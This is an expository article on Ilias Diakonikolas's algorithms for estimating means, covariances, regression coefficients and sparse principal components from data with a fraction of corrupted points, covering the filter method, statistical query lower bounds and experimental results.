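# Ilias Diakonikolas on robust linear regression and robust sparse estimation

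## Estimating from partly corrupted data

Robust statistics studies how to make estimates when some of the data does not come from the assumed distribution. The field goes back to John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s, and its classical theory established how accurate an estimate can be when, for example, one data point in twenty is wrong. But nobody knew how to compute such estimates in a reasonable time for data with many coordinates.

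Ilias Diakonikolas, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, works on this computational side. With Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart, he wrote *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), which gave the first efficient algorithms that estimate the mean and covariance of a high-dimensional Gaussian from corrupted data with an error that does not grow with the number of coordinates. The six won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for this paper (European Association for Theoretical Computer Science, *The 2026 Gödel Prize*, 2026). Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2023) covers the field that grew out of this work.

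*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives two practical motives. The first is biological data such as gene-expression measurements, where mislabelled samples and faulty measurements produce systematic outliers that take painstaking manual work to remove. The second is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake examples in a machine-learning model's training data, for instance by opening a fake user account. In both cases the outliers are correlated with one another, which makes them much more harmful than scattered errors. The paper also reports an experiment with a spam classifier trained on emails from the Enron corporation. The classifier's test error was 3% on clean data. When 1% of the data was corrupted, the error rose to between 13.4% and 20.5% with other outlier-removal methods, and to a little over 7% with the paper's method.

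### Huber and strong contamination

Two models describe how the data may have been corrupted. In both, the inliers come from a distribution P, and the corruption rate ε is below one half.

In Huber contamination, each sample comes from P with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution N with probability ε. The adversary may have full knowledge of P and the algorithm, but must choose N before sampling begins and can only add points. In strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n samples drawn from P, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

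Strong contamination is harder to handle than Huber contamination because the adversary can see the sample and choose which inliers to delete. A strong adversary can also imitate Huber contamination by deleting inliers at random and replacing them with draws from N. (The number of outliers under Huber contamination varies a little around εn, but a slightly larger ε accounts for this.) So an algorithm that withstands strong contamination also withstands Huber contamination, but not necessarily the reverse.

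Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare the strong adversary, who sees the sample before corrupting it, with one who can likewise delete and add points but must commit to a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. They prove the two equivalent up to a polynomial factor in the sample size. To withstand the strong adversary, they take an algorithm that withstands the committed one, request a larger sample, and run the algorithm on a random part of it. If the original algorithm used n samples, their bound requires on the order of n⁴, times a factor that depends on how many values a corrupted point can take. Much of the work on regression concerns the difference between d samples and d², where d is the dimension. In sparse estimation, where the unknown vector has at most k non-zero coordinates, the difference is between about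 k samples and k², ignoring logarithmic factors. A fourth-power increase is larger than either difference, so for those results it still matters which model one assumes.

### Error, samples and running time

How good an estimator is depends on its error, its sample complexity (how many samples it needs to reach that error) and its running time. An estimator that does well on two of these can still be useless because of the third.

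A basic problem is to estimate the mean μ of a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, where the error is the Euclidean distance between the estimate and μ. Without outliers, the sample mean has an error of about √(d/n), which becomes arbitrarily small with enough data. With outliers, no estimator can guarantee an error below order ε, however large the sample. If two Gaussians have means a distance of order ε apart, a Huber adversary can add outliers to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and it is then impossible to tell from the data which Gaussian produced the inliers.

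That floor does not depend on the dimension d, and it can be reached with unlimited computing. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a procedure that attains error of order ε from order d/ε² samples, about as many as clean data would require for the same accuracy, but it takes time exponential in d. An error that grows with d therefore comes from the estimator rather than the problem. If the error is ε√d, then with 10,000 coordinates and 1% outliers it is about 1, as large as the standard deviation of the data in any one direction. Reducing it to 0.1 would require that no more than one point in a thousand be corrupted. Before 2016, every known efficient estimator for this problem had an error that grew polynomially with the dimension.

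The error of the coordinate-by-coordinate median can grow with the dimension. Suppose the inliers follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In one dimension the median is robust: if 5% of the data are outliers, all far to the right, the median sits at the 52.6th percentile of the inliers, which is 0.066 too high however far out the outliers lie. In d dimensions, with a true mean of 0, an adversary can place every outlier at (1, 1, …, 1). This moves the median by 0.066 in every coordinate, so the combined error is 0.066√d, or 6.6 when d = 10,000. The sample mean would move by only 5. The outliers also don't look odd individually, because their distance from the true mean is √d = 100, about the same as a typical inlier's.

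Tukey's generalisation of the median takes account of all directions instead of the d axes alone. It has the right error, but it is NP-hard to compute in general. For this Gaussian problem under strong contamination the options compare as follows, with constants left out:

| Estimator | Error | Samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | unbounded | no number helps | fast |
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d | log(d)/ε² | fast |
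| Tukey median | ε | d/ε² | exponential in d for the best known algorithms |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε², up to logarithmic factors | polynomial |

### The filter

The 2016 method, in the last row, relies on the fact that outliers that shift the mean greatly also raise the variance greatly. A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the inliers come from N(0,1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and 5% of the points are outliers from N(t,1). The mean of all the data is then 0.05t, and the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × t². At t = 20, the mean moves by 1 and the variance rises from 1 to 20. At t = 2, the mean moves by 0.1 and the variance rises to 1.19.

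An adversary who controls few points has to put them far away to move the mean much, and the variance grows with the square of that distance. When a fraction ε of added outliers shifts the mean by δ, the variance goes up by about δ²/ε. Conversely, if the variance exceeds its proper value by λ, added outliers can have moved the mean by no more than about √(ελ). So if the variance is normal, they have moved the mean very little, even if many of them are still in the data.

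In d dimensions, the same reasoning applies along every line. Outliers that shift the sample mean make the variance too large in the direction of the shift. The direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, which standard routines compute quickly, so there is no need to try directions one by one. For the outliers at (1, 1, …, 1) with d = 10,000, that direction is the diagonal, along which the inliers have variance 1 and the full data set has variance of about 476.

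The filter is a loop built on this computation:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is close to what inliers alone would give, return the sample mean.
3. Otherwise project all points onto that direction, remove extreme ones, and go back to the first step.

The rule is to remove points only where the tail holds clearly more of them than inliers alone would put there. For t = 2 again, about 0.13% of all the data are inliers above 3 and 0.79% are outliers above 3, so removing all points above 3 removes six outliers for every inlier. Removing all points above 1 would remove three and a half inliers for every outlier and make matters worse.

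The 2019 survey states the rule exactly for Gaussian inliers. Along any direction, at most a fraction e^(−s²/2) of the inliers should lie further than 2s + 2 from their mean. The filter searches for an s at which more than four times that fraction of the data lie that far out, after allowing for the displacement of the sample mean. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such an s exists whenever the variance is clearly excessive, and that inliers then make up less than a third of the points removed. Each pass may remove some inliers, but the number of outliers remaining plus the number of inliers lost falls every time, so the loop ends with an acceptable variance. Their version removes nothing when the excess is only 0.19, as at t = 2, which leaves an error of 0.1.

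Under strong contamination the filter's error is ε√log(1/ε), slightly above the floor, because the adversary can delete inliers. Suppose the adversary removes the top 5% of a sample from N(0,1) and replaces them with points at −2. The mean moves by 0.20, twice as far as in the example with t = 2, but the variance falls to 0.94, so a test for excess variance cannot detect the change.

All of this assumes that one knows what variance the inliers should have. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) showed that the filter needs about d/ε² samples to estimate the mean when the covariance is known, and about d²/ε² to estimate an unknown covariance. Both figures are optimal up to logarithmic factors, given the strict measure of covariance error they used. If one knows only that the inliers' variance is at most 1 in every direction, the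 filter has no Gaussian tail to compare the data with. A version with a random cut-off then achieves an error of order √ε, the best possible under this weak assumption.

The same 2017 paper reports that a naive implementation using the constants from the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so Diakonikolas and his coauthors tuned the cut-off empirically. After tuning, the filter's error on synthetic data stayed nearly flat as the dimension rose into the hundreds, while the error of every earlier method they tried grew. They also tested the filter on genetic data from Europeans, whose two main directions of variation are known to reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples destroyed the map, and the filter restored it. The algorithms for regression and sparse estimation are largely variations on the filter's loop, applied to other quantities or to a restricted set of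 directions.

### Statistical query algorithms

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm asks an oracle for averages over the distribution that produces the data, instead of seeing individual data points. For each query, it submits a function f that assigns every possible data point a value between −1 and 1. The oracle may return any number within τ of the average of f, where τ is the query's tolerance. Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s. It is attractive because researchers can prove how many queries a task requires without relying on unproved assumptions about what computers can do.

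The statistical query model has no samples, so comparing it with ordinary algorithms requires converting tolerance into sample size. A query can be answered from real data by averaging f over n independent samples. Since f takes values between −1 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 1 and that of the average is at most 1/√n, so about 1/τ² samples are enough to bring it down to τ. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore corresponds to about 10,000 samples, and a tolerance of 1/d to about d². The correspondence is inexact because one set of samples can be used to answer many queries. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) nonetheless use it in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* to turn a bound on tolerance into a statement about data.

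The filter fits the SQ model because it uses the entries of a covariance matrix and the share of points beyond a cut-off, which are both averages. In *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) remarked that all the recent algorithms for robust high-dimensional estimation fit it too. A limit on SQ algorithms therefore applies to all of them, though not to every possible efficient algorithm.

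Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time statistical query (SQ) algorithm can estimate a Gaussian mean to error of order ε when an adversary can delete inliers as well as add outliers, even if the adversary must commit before the sample is drawn. An efficient algorithm does reach that error under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add outliers.

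## Linear regression when covariates and labels are both corrupted

Linear regression predicts a number y, the label, from a vector X of d covariates. The standard model is y = β·X + η, where β is an unknown vector of coefficients and η is random noise with standard deviation σ. The usual estimator, ordinary least squares, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the label minus its predicted value.

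A few outliers can ruin this estimator. Suppose there is a single covariate with mean 0 and variance 1, the true slope is 1, and there is no noise, so every inlier lies on the line y = x. Suppose also that 1% of the points are outliers at x = 10, y = −10. The least-squares slope for a line through the origin is the average of xy divided by the average of x². The inliers contribute 0.99 to the average of xy and the outliers contribute −1, so the slope falls from 1 to about 0.

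These outliers have large residuals. They lie 10 below the fitted line, while the inliers' residuals have a standard deviation of about 1. If the adversary moves the outliers to x = 100, y = −100, the fitted slope becomes −0.98 and their residuals shrink to about −2, no larger than a typical inlier's, so discarding points with large residuals does not help. Median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals, handles corrupted labels well, but here it gives a slope of −1. An adversary who controls the covariates can place points so far out that the fitted line has to pass close to them.

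In their 2018 paper *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that withstands such an adversary under strong contamination of the pairs (X, y). They assumed that the inliers' covariates are Gaussian with identity covariance (uncorrelated, each with variance 1) and that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the covariates. The error is the distance between the estimate and β, and no estimator can guarantee an error below order σε, however large the sample. The algorithm achieves σε log(1/ε) from about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

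### From regression to mean estimation

Multiplying each covariate vector X by its label y turns regression into mean estimation. When the covariates have identity covariance, the mean of yX is β, because X(X·β) averages to β and the noise contributes nothing on average. A robust estimate of this mean is therefore a robust estimate of β.

The filter requires the inliers' covariance of yX, which depends on the unknown β. It equals (σ² + ‖β‖²)I + ββᵀ, where ‖β‖ is the length of β and I is the identity matrix. The term σ² + ‖β‖² is the variance of the labels, which is easy to estimate robustly. For ββᵀ, the algorithm uses the current sample mean of yX in place of β. It then runs the usual filter loop, removing extreme points in the direction where the observed covariance differs most from this estimate.

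The resulting error is of order ε log(1/ε)·√(σ² + ‖β‖²). The logarithmic factor was only √log(1/ε) for a Gaussian mean, but yX is a product of Gaussian variables and has heavier tails, so an adversary can shift its mean further by deleting extreme inliers. The more serious weakness is the dependence on ‖β‖. When the labels contain no noise, the floor σε is zero, but the error bound still grows in proportion to ‖β‖.

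Repeating the procedure on the residuals fixes this. Given a first estimate β̂, the residuals y − β̂·X also follow a linear model, with the same noise and a shorter coefficient vector, β − β̂. Suppose ε log(1/ε), multiplied by its constant, is 0.1, with σ = 1 and ‖β‖ = 100. The first round leaves an error of about 10. The second leaves 0.1 × √(1 + 10²), or about 1.0, and the next two leave 0.14 and 0.10. The error then levels off because noise accounts for nearly all the variation in the residuals.

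### Reusing one batch of samples

If every round draws a fresh batch of about d/ε² samples, the total grows with the number of rounds, which is about log ‖β‖. Using the same batch throughout would avoid this growth, but then β̂ depends on the points that the next round filters. The filter works only if the inliers' products (y − β̂·X)X have a sample covariance close to its expected value. For a given ε, about d samples are enough to ensure this for one fixed β̂, but ensuring it for all possible β̂ at once takes about d².

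A single inlier can make the filter find excess variance in a sample without any outliers. Let d = 1,000, n = 100,000, σ = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, and let β̂ be the unit vector in the direction of an inlier X₁. The length of X₁ is about √1,000 ≈ 32, so the predicted label is about 32, while the actual label is probably within 2 or 3 of zero. The residual is therefore about −32, and its product with X₁ has length about 1,000. The square of that length, divided by n, adds about 10 to a second moment that should be about 5.

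Diakonikolas and colleagues noticed that only points with large residuals do this. In the example, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.7, so the residual at X₁ is 18 standard deviations from zero. Their algorithm temporarily sets aside every point whose residual exceeds 6√ln(1/ε) standard deviations, which is about 13 for ε = 0.01. They prove that with only about d/ε² samples, the sample covariance of the remaining products is close to its expected value for all β̂ simultaneously. After each round, the algorithm puts the set-aside points back, since they may include more inliers than outliers.

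### The final algorithm

Even with one batch, the number of rounds still grows with log ‖β‖. The final version removes this dependence by starting from ordinary least squares:

1. Fit least squares to the current data and call the result β′. Estimate the standard deviation of the residuals from their interquartile range, the width of the middle half, which a few outliers barely affect.
2. If the mean squared residual is clearly larger than this estimate implies, remove points with extreme residuals and go back to step 1.
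3. Set aside the points with very large residuals and average (y − β′·X)X over the rest. If the variance of X in the direction of that average is clearly above 1, remove points that are extreme in that direction and go back to step 1.
4. Find the direction in which the products (y − β′·X)X vary most, again leaving out the set-aside points. If they vary too much, remove the extreme ones and go back to step 1.
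5. Otherwise return β′.

The outliers at x = 10, y = −10 fail the check in step 2. Those at x = 100, y = −100 pass it but fail in step 3 because they raise the variance of x from 1 to about 101. Step 4 is for outliers that are only moderately unusual in both X and the residual. If 1% of the points lie three standard deviations out in both, they raise each variance by 0.08 but the second moment of their product by 0.80.

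The proof that β′ is accurate compares two averages of (y − β′·X)X. Over the data in hand the average is exactly zero, which is a basic property of least squares. Over the distribution of the inliers it is β − β′. Once the data pass all the checks, these averages can differ by no more than δ√(σ² + ‖β − β′‖²), where δ is of order ε log(1/ε). (Steps 2 and 3 ensure that the set-aside points contribute little to the difference.) So

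‖β − β′‖ ≤ δ√(σ² + ‖β − β′‖²) ≤ δ(σ + ‖β − β′‖),

and rearranging gives ‖β − β′‖ ≤ δσ/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.1 the error is at most 0.11σ, whatever the length of β. The loop runs at most n times, because every pass that does not end it removes at least one point.

### Weaker assumptions about the covariates

Sivaraman Balakrishnan, Simon Du, Jerry Li and Aarti Singh had already reduced regression to mean estimation in 2017, in work on sparse regression under Huber contamination. Their error bound grows with ‖β‖, and their algorithm needs an upper limit on ‖β‖ in advance. The number of samples it uses is quadratic in the dimension, and it relies on the ellipsoid method, a convex optimisation technique that is too slow for high dimensions. The 2018 algorithm improves on all of this.

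Other work gives up some accuracy to cover more distributions. Adam Klivans, Pravesh Kothari and Raghu Meka (2018) assumed only that the data are hypercontractive, which means that in every direction the moments up to some order k are bounded by powers of the variance. Their algorithm also needs this bound to have a proof of a simple algebraic form. Its mean squared prediction error exceeds the best possible by a fraction of order ε^(1−2/k). Under similar assumptions, Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, reduced this excess to order ε^(2−2/k) when the noise is independent of the covariates, and proved that no estimator can do better under these assumptions. With k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions are 10% and 0.1%, ignoring constants.

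Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Bakshi and Prasad show that if the covariates are only known to have bounded covariance, no estimator can guarantee that its error vanishes as ε goes to zero, even when the inliers lie exactly on a line. Their method also applies to Gaussian covariates, where it matches the rate ε log(1/ε) and allows the noise to depend on the covariates, but its running time is then n raised to a power of order log(1/ε), which is superpolynomial. The 2018 algorithm runs in polynomial time because it uses exact knowledge of the covariates' distribution, which is a strong assumption for real data.

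The algorithm can be extended to Gaussian covariates with an unknown covariance Σ. In this case, the mean of yX is Σβ instead of β, and the variance that the filters need in each direction is unknown. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore first estimate Σ with the 2016 robust covariance estimator. They use the estimate to rescale the covariates so that their covariance is nearly the identity, then run the regression algorithm as before. They prove that the same guarantee holds as long as the rescaled covariance is within a factor 1 ± ε of the identity in every direction.

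The covariance step takes about d²/ε² additional samples, but these need no labels, which helps when labels are expensive, such as when each requires a medical diagnosis. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs 100,000 labelled points and 100 million unlabelled ones. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) point out in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* that, with these samples, neither the error nor the tolerable corruption rate depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the covariates' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. Error here means prediction error, which weights each direction by how much the covariates vary along it. A lower bound in the 2018 paper suggests that efficient algorithms need about d² samples to achieve an error this small.

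### Removing the logarithm

The 2018 algorithm's error exceeds the lower bound σε by a factor of log(1/ε). Later efficient algorithms still exceeded it by a factor of at least √log(1/ε), and Bakshi and Prasad called removing the logarithm an outstanding open question. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues answered it for Huber contamination and identity covariance in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023). Their algorithm has error of order σε and uses about d/ε² samples. Its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data, apart from a term that depends only on ε.

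It starts from an earlier algorithm's estimate and works on the residuals, so the remaining β has length at most of order σε log(1/ε). It then selects points according to y instead of multiplying X by y. Among inliers with a given label y, X is Gaussian with mean yβ/(σ² + ‖β‖²), and its covariance is very close to the identity because β is short. This avoids the heavy tails of the product yX and reduces the problem to estimating a Gaussian mean proportional to β. For labels of size about σ, an error of ε in that mean becomes an error of about σε in β.

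Diakonikolas and colleagues select points by rejection sampling, which keeps each point at random with a probability that depends on its label. If the algorithm instead kept only the points whose labels fell in a narrow band containing 1% of the inliers, an adversary with ε = 0.01 could put every outlier in that band, and outliers would make up half of the selected points.

The mean estimator also had to improve. A filter that checks one direction at a time can only bring the largest variance to within about ε log(1/ε) of 1. The 2023 version checks many directions together, which exposes points that are slightly too far out in all of them. This brings the variance to within order ε of 1 in all but a small number of directions, which the algorithm handles separately with a slower search.

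For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6 and its square root is 2.1, so constant factors could easily cancel the practical gain over earlier methods. The result matters mainly because it shows that, under Huber contamination, an efficient algorithm can achieve the best possible accuracy up to a constant factor. It doesn't extend to strong contamination, where the lower bound for Gaussian means already rules out such accuracy for efficient statistical query algorithms.

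### When only the labels are corrupted

The floor σε applies when outliers can have any covariates. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, studied a milder model in which all covariates are clean and Gaussian with identity covariance. Each label is corrupt with probability ε, and a corrupt label may depend on its covariates in any way. With unlimited computing, the best possible error is of order

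σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is about 2.718. When covariates may also be corrupt, the second term is ε alone, so no amount of data brings the error below order σε. Here the error goes to zero as the sample grows, even if ε stays at 10%. But it does so extremely slowly. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, going from a million samples to a million million only halves the second term.

The improvement comes from points with large covariates. In one dimension, corrupting a fraction ε of the labels at a given x can shift their median by order σε, regardless of x. But a slope error of b shifts the prediction by b·x, so labels at large x constrain the slope more. Median regression restricted to points with |x| ≥ t has error about (σ/t)(1/√n(t) + ε), where n(t) is the number of such points. Of a million points, about 2,700 have |x| ≥ 3. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.04σ for these points alone,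 compared with about 0.1σ for median regression on all the data. The extreme covariates are trustworthy here and carry the most information, whereas robust methods usually discard extreme points. Covariates with heavier tails than a Gaussian's allow an even faster rate.

This contradicts a lower bound that Geoffrey Chinot published in 2020, which implied that clean covariates bring no improvement in this model. Diakonikolas and colleagues found the error in the proof's construction, which changes the distribution of the covariates even though the model requires them to be clean. They also showed that Chinot's broader conclusion holds if the corruption rate may vary with x and only has to average ε. An adversary can then concentrate the corrupt labels on the points with large covariates and cancel the advantage those points provide. The improved rate thus depends on the assumption that no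 region of the covariates has a corruption rate above ε.

High dimensions also create a computational obstacle. Nearly all Gaussian covariate vectors have about the same length, √d, so selecting the long ones does not help. The optimal estimator looks for points with large covariates along each direction separately, and searching over all directions is infeasible when d is large. Ordinary median regression is efficient and has an error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do fundamentally better. They prove that a statistical query algorithm with error σδ, for δ smaller than ε, must either make a number of queries exponential in a power of d or use a precision that corresponds to d^(c(ε/δ)²) samples, for some constant c. With unlimited computation, the number of samples needed would be proportional to d, times a factor that depends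 only on ε and δ. They obtain a similar bound for low-degree polynomial tests, which decide between two hypotheses by evaluating a polynomial of the data.

A smaller gap appears even when the label errors are independent of the covariates and a fraction α of the labels is exactly right. About d/α samples then suffice to recover β exactly, but known efficient algorithms need about d/α². *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical query evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor 1/α².

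## Sparse means and sparse principal components with outliers

A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its d coordinates are non-zero. In gene-expression data, for example, two groups of patients may differ in the activity of a few dozen genes out of 20,000. Sparsity greatly reduces the amount of data an estimator needs, even when nobody knows in advance which coordinates matter. Three estimation problems take this form, each with a fraction ε of corrupted samples:

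- **Sparse mean estimation.** The inliers follow N(μ, I), a Gaussian with identity covariance and an unknown k-sparse mean μ.
- **Sparse PCA.** The inliers follow N(0, I + ρvvᵀ), where v is an unknown k-sparse vector of length 1. Their variance is 1 + ρ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The task is to find v, up to its sign.
- **Sparse linear regression.** The labels are y = β·X + η, as in ordinary regression, but β is k-sparse.

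With unlimited computation, about k log(d)/ε² samples are enough to estimate a k-sparse mean in d dimensions to error of order ε, compared with d/ε² for an arbitrary mean. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 9,200 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants.

### The search for sparse directions

The ordinary filter cannot work with so few samples. It searches for directions with excess variance, and when n is close to d, even clean data have some. With 10,000 clean Gaussian samples in 10,000 dimensions, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 4 instead of 1.

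These chance directions usually involve nearly all the coordinates, so a sparse estimator can ignore them. If the estimate and μ are both k-sparse, their difference has at most 2k non-zero coordinates, and only the variance along 2k-sparse directions matters. A sparse filter should therefore look for the sparse direction with the largest variance. But trying every set of coordinates is impractical, since there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 out of 10,000, and no efficient algorithm is likely to work for every covariance matrix. Siu On Chan, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that even approximating the largest sparse variance to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard.

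Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh got around this in 2017 by enlarging the set they searched. The variance along v is the sum of Σᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of coordinates, where Σ is the covariance matrix, so it depends on v only through the matrix vvᵀ. That matrix has trace 1, and if v is k-sparse, the absolute values of the entries of vvᵀ add up to at most k. Their program searches all positive semidefinite matrices with these two properties, whether or not they come from a single sparse direction. This problem is convex and can be solved in polynomial time, but their estimator has to solve it at every step of the ellipsoid method, which is already slow.

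### A filter based on the largest covariances

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, replaced the convex program with a much simpler bound. For a k-sparse direction v, only k² entries of the sample covariance minus the identity affect the excess variance along v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excess is at most the square root of the sum of the squares of those entries. Computing this quantity for the k² entries largest in absolute value therefore bounds the excess variance in every k-sparse direction at once, and finding those entries only requires sorting.

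The algorithm, which withstands strong contamination, works as follows:

1. Subtract the identity from the sample covariance. Select the k largest diagonal entries and the k² − k largest off-diagonal ones, by absolute value.
2. If their joint norm is at most of order ε log(1/ε), return the sample mean with all but its k largest coordinates set to zero.
3. Otherwise, look only at the coordinates that the selected entries involve. If some direction there has excess variance, remove the points that are extreme along it and go back to step 1.
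4. If no direction does, compute a quadratic score for each point from the selected entries, remove the points with extreme scores and go back to step 1.

With an excess variance of λ, outliers can shift the mean by about √(ελ), so the threshold in step 2 gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε), the same as the ordinary filter. The algorithm needs about k² log(d)/ε² samples, up to further logarithmic factors.

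Step 3 is a linear filter because it projects the points onto a line. It isn't enough by itself, because many small covariances can have a large joint norm without producing much variance in any direction. Suppose k = 100 and 5% of the points are outliers whose coordinates come in strongly correlated pairs, which raises 9,900 off-diagonal entries to 0.0475. The joint norm is 0.0475 × √9,900, or about 4.7, but no direction has an excess variance above 0.0475. These outliers can leave the mean unchanged, but they keep the norm too high for the algorithm to stop.

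The quadratic filter in step 4 removes them. Let A be the matrix that contains the selected entries and zeros elsewhere, let ‖A‖ be their joint norm, and let m be the sample mean. The score of a point x is

p(x) = [(x − m)ᵀA(x − m) − tr A] / ‖A‖,

where tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries. Over inliers the score averages about zero, with a spread of order 1. Over all the data it averages exactly ‖A‖, so the outliers must account for nearly all of that average. In the example, they make up 5% of the data and score about 4.7/0.05 = 94 each. The filter looks for a cut-off T such that the share of points scoring beyond T exceeds roughly 9e^(−T/4), which is three times the most that inliers should contribute. At most about a third of the points it removes are then inliers.

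### Experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data, with ten trials per setting. One test used what they call linear-hiding noise. The inliers follow N(0, I). Half of the outliers have mean 1 in each coordinate of a hidden set of size k. The other half have mean zero and variance 2 in every coordinate outside that set.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the sample mean is off by 0.05 in each of the 100 hidden coordinates, or by 0.5 in Euclidean norm. The second group of outliers evens out the variances to about 1.05 in every coordinate, hidden or not. The covariances between hidden coordinates are about 0.0475, with a joint norm of again about 4.7. The shifted outliers have a quadratic score of about 90, while more than 99% of inliers score below 10.

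In the experiment, the full algorithm removed these outliers and nearly matched an oracle that knows which points are inliers. A version with only the linear filter did not remove them even with large samples, and its error grew like ε√k. The paper's explanation is that the hidden set cannot be identified from the variances. This does not quite fit the published pseudocode, which also selects coordinates by their covariances. With enough samples, that selection would find the hidden set, and the linear filter would then find a variance of about 5.75 along the direction in which the outliers are shifted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the quadratic filter works, but weaker evidence that this kind of noise requires it.

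Outliers shifted by 2 in every coordinate were easier to remove. The linear filter removed them, and so did the ordinary filter, though it needed more samples. Two simpler methods, one that discards points with obviously extreme coordinates and one that compares the means of random halves of the data, had errors that grew with k. A third test deleted the inliers furthest out on one side of a sparse direction and put outliers on the other side. Even the oracle had an error of order ε√log(1/ε), because it could not recover the deleted points, and the algorithm's error was about twice as large.

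With k = 10 and d = 300, the algorithm finished in 0.015 seconds on data with a constant shift, while the convex method took 10 seconds for its first step alone. The number of samples needed seemed to grow like k rather than k². This is consistent with the evidence that efficient algorithms need about k² samples, because that evidence concerns outliers designed to be as hard to detect as possible.

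### Filtering for sparse PCA

The same paper gives a filter for sparse PCA. Over the inliers, the matrix XXᵀ − I averages to ρvvᵀ, which has at most k² non-zero entries, so finding v amounts to estimating a sparse mean in d² dimensions. An adversary who replaces a small fraction of the points cannot remove much of the variance along v, but can create large entries elsewhere in the matrix to disguise the true ones.

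The algorithm therefore selects the k² largest entries of the average of XXᵀ − I and checks whether outliers have distorted them. For each data point, it forms a vector from the corresponding k² products of coordinates, then looks for a direction in which these vectors vary more than they would without outliers. If it finds one, it removes the points that are extreme in that direction and starts again. Otherwise, the selected entries are nearly correct, and the algorithm estimates v by the top eigenvector of the matrix they form.

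How much the products should vary depends on v, so the algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the inliers' covariance and improves it in rounds. If the current estimate has error δ, the next has error of order √(εδ) + ε log(1/ε). With ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, an initial error of 1 falls to 0.15, then to 0.08, and levels off at about 0.07. The final error in v is of order ε log(1/ε)/ρ, since a weaker spike is harder to locate.

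The proof requires k⁴/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjectured that about k² would suffice for the same algorithm. In their experiments, which used one simple kind of outlier, the algorithm needed fewer samples than a non-sparse method for k up to roughly √d. The k⁴ bound guarantees this advantage only for k up to about the fourth root of d. For d = 10,000, the fourth root is 10 and the square root is 100.

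### Optimal error under Huber contamination

In *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) removed the logarithmic factors from the error in all three problems. Their efficient algorithms reach error of order ε for the mean, ε/ρ for PCA and σε for regression, which is optimal up to constants. Each algorithm uses about k² log(d)/ε² samples, times a power of log(1/ε).

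A filter that checks one direction at a time has to allow excess variance of order ε log(1/ε). Even among clean Gaussian points, the most extreme fraction ε have squared distances of order log(1/ε) from the mean in that direction, so a stricter filter could remove too many inliers. The 2023 algorithm for non-sparse data avoids this limit by checking many directions together and separately handling the few that still have excess variance.

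To do the same with sparse data, the 2024 algorithm must separate the suspicious part of the space from the rest. The 2019 approach makes this possible because a selection of k² entries involves a limited number of coordinates, whereas the matrices in the 2017 convex program can involve every coordinate. The 2024 algorithm selects k rows with k entries each to maximize their joint norm, sets aside all the coordinates they involve, and repeats this on the remaining coordinates, about log(1/ε) times in total.

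If the average norm of these selections exceeds a constant times ε, the algorithm sums each point's corresponding quadratic scores and reduces the weight of points with very high totals. Outliers lose about log(1/ε) times as much weight as inliers, so the inliers lose at most a fraction of order ε/log(1/ε) overall. Losing that many inliers, even the most extreme ones, shifts the mean by less than order ε.

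Once the average norm is small enough, the last selection must have a norm of order ε too. The weighted sample mean is then accurate on all coordinates except the roughly k² log(1/ε) that the algorithm has set aside. The algorithm estimates the mean on those by running the non-sparse algorithm on fresh samples. With d = 1,000,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, this second step involves about 460 coordinates, ignoring constants.

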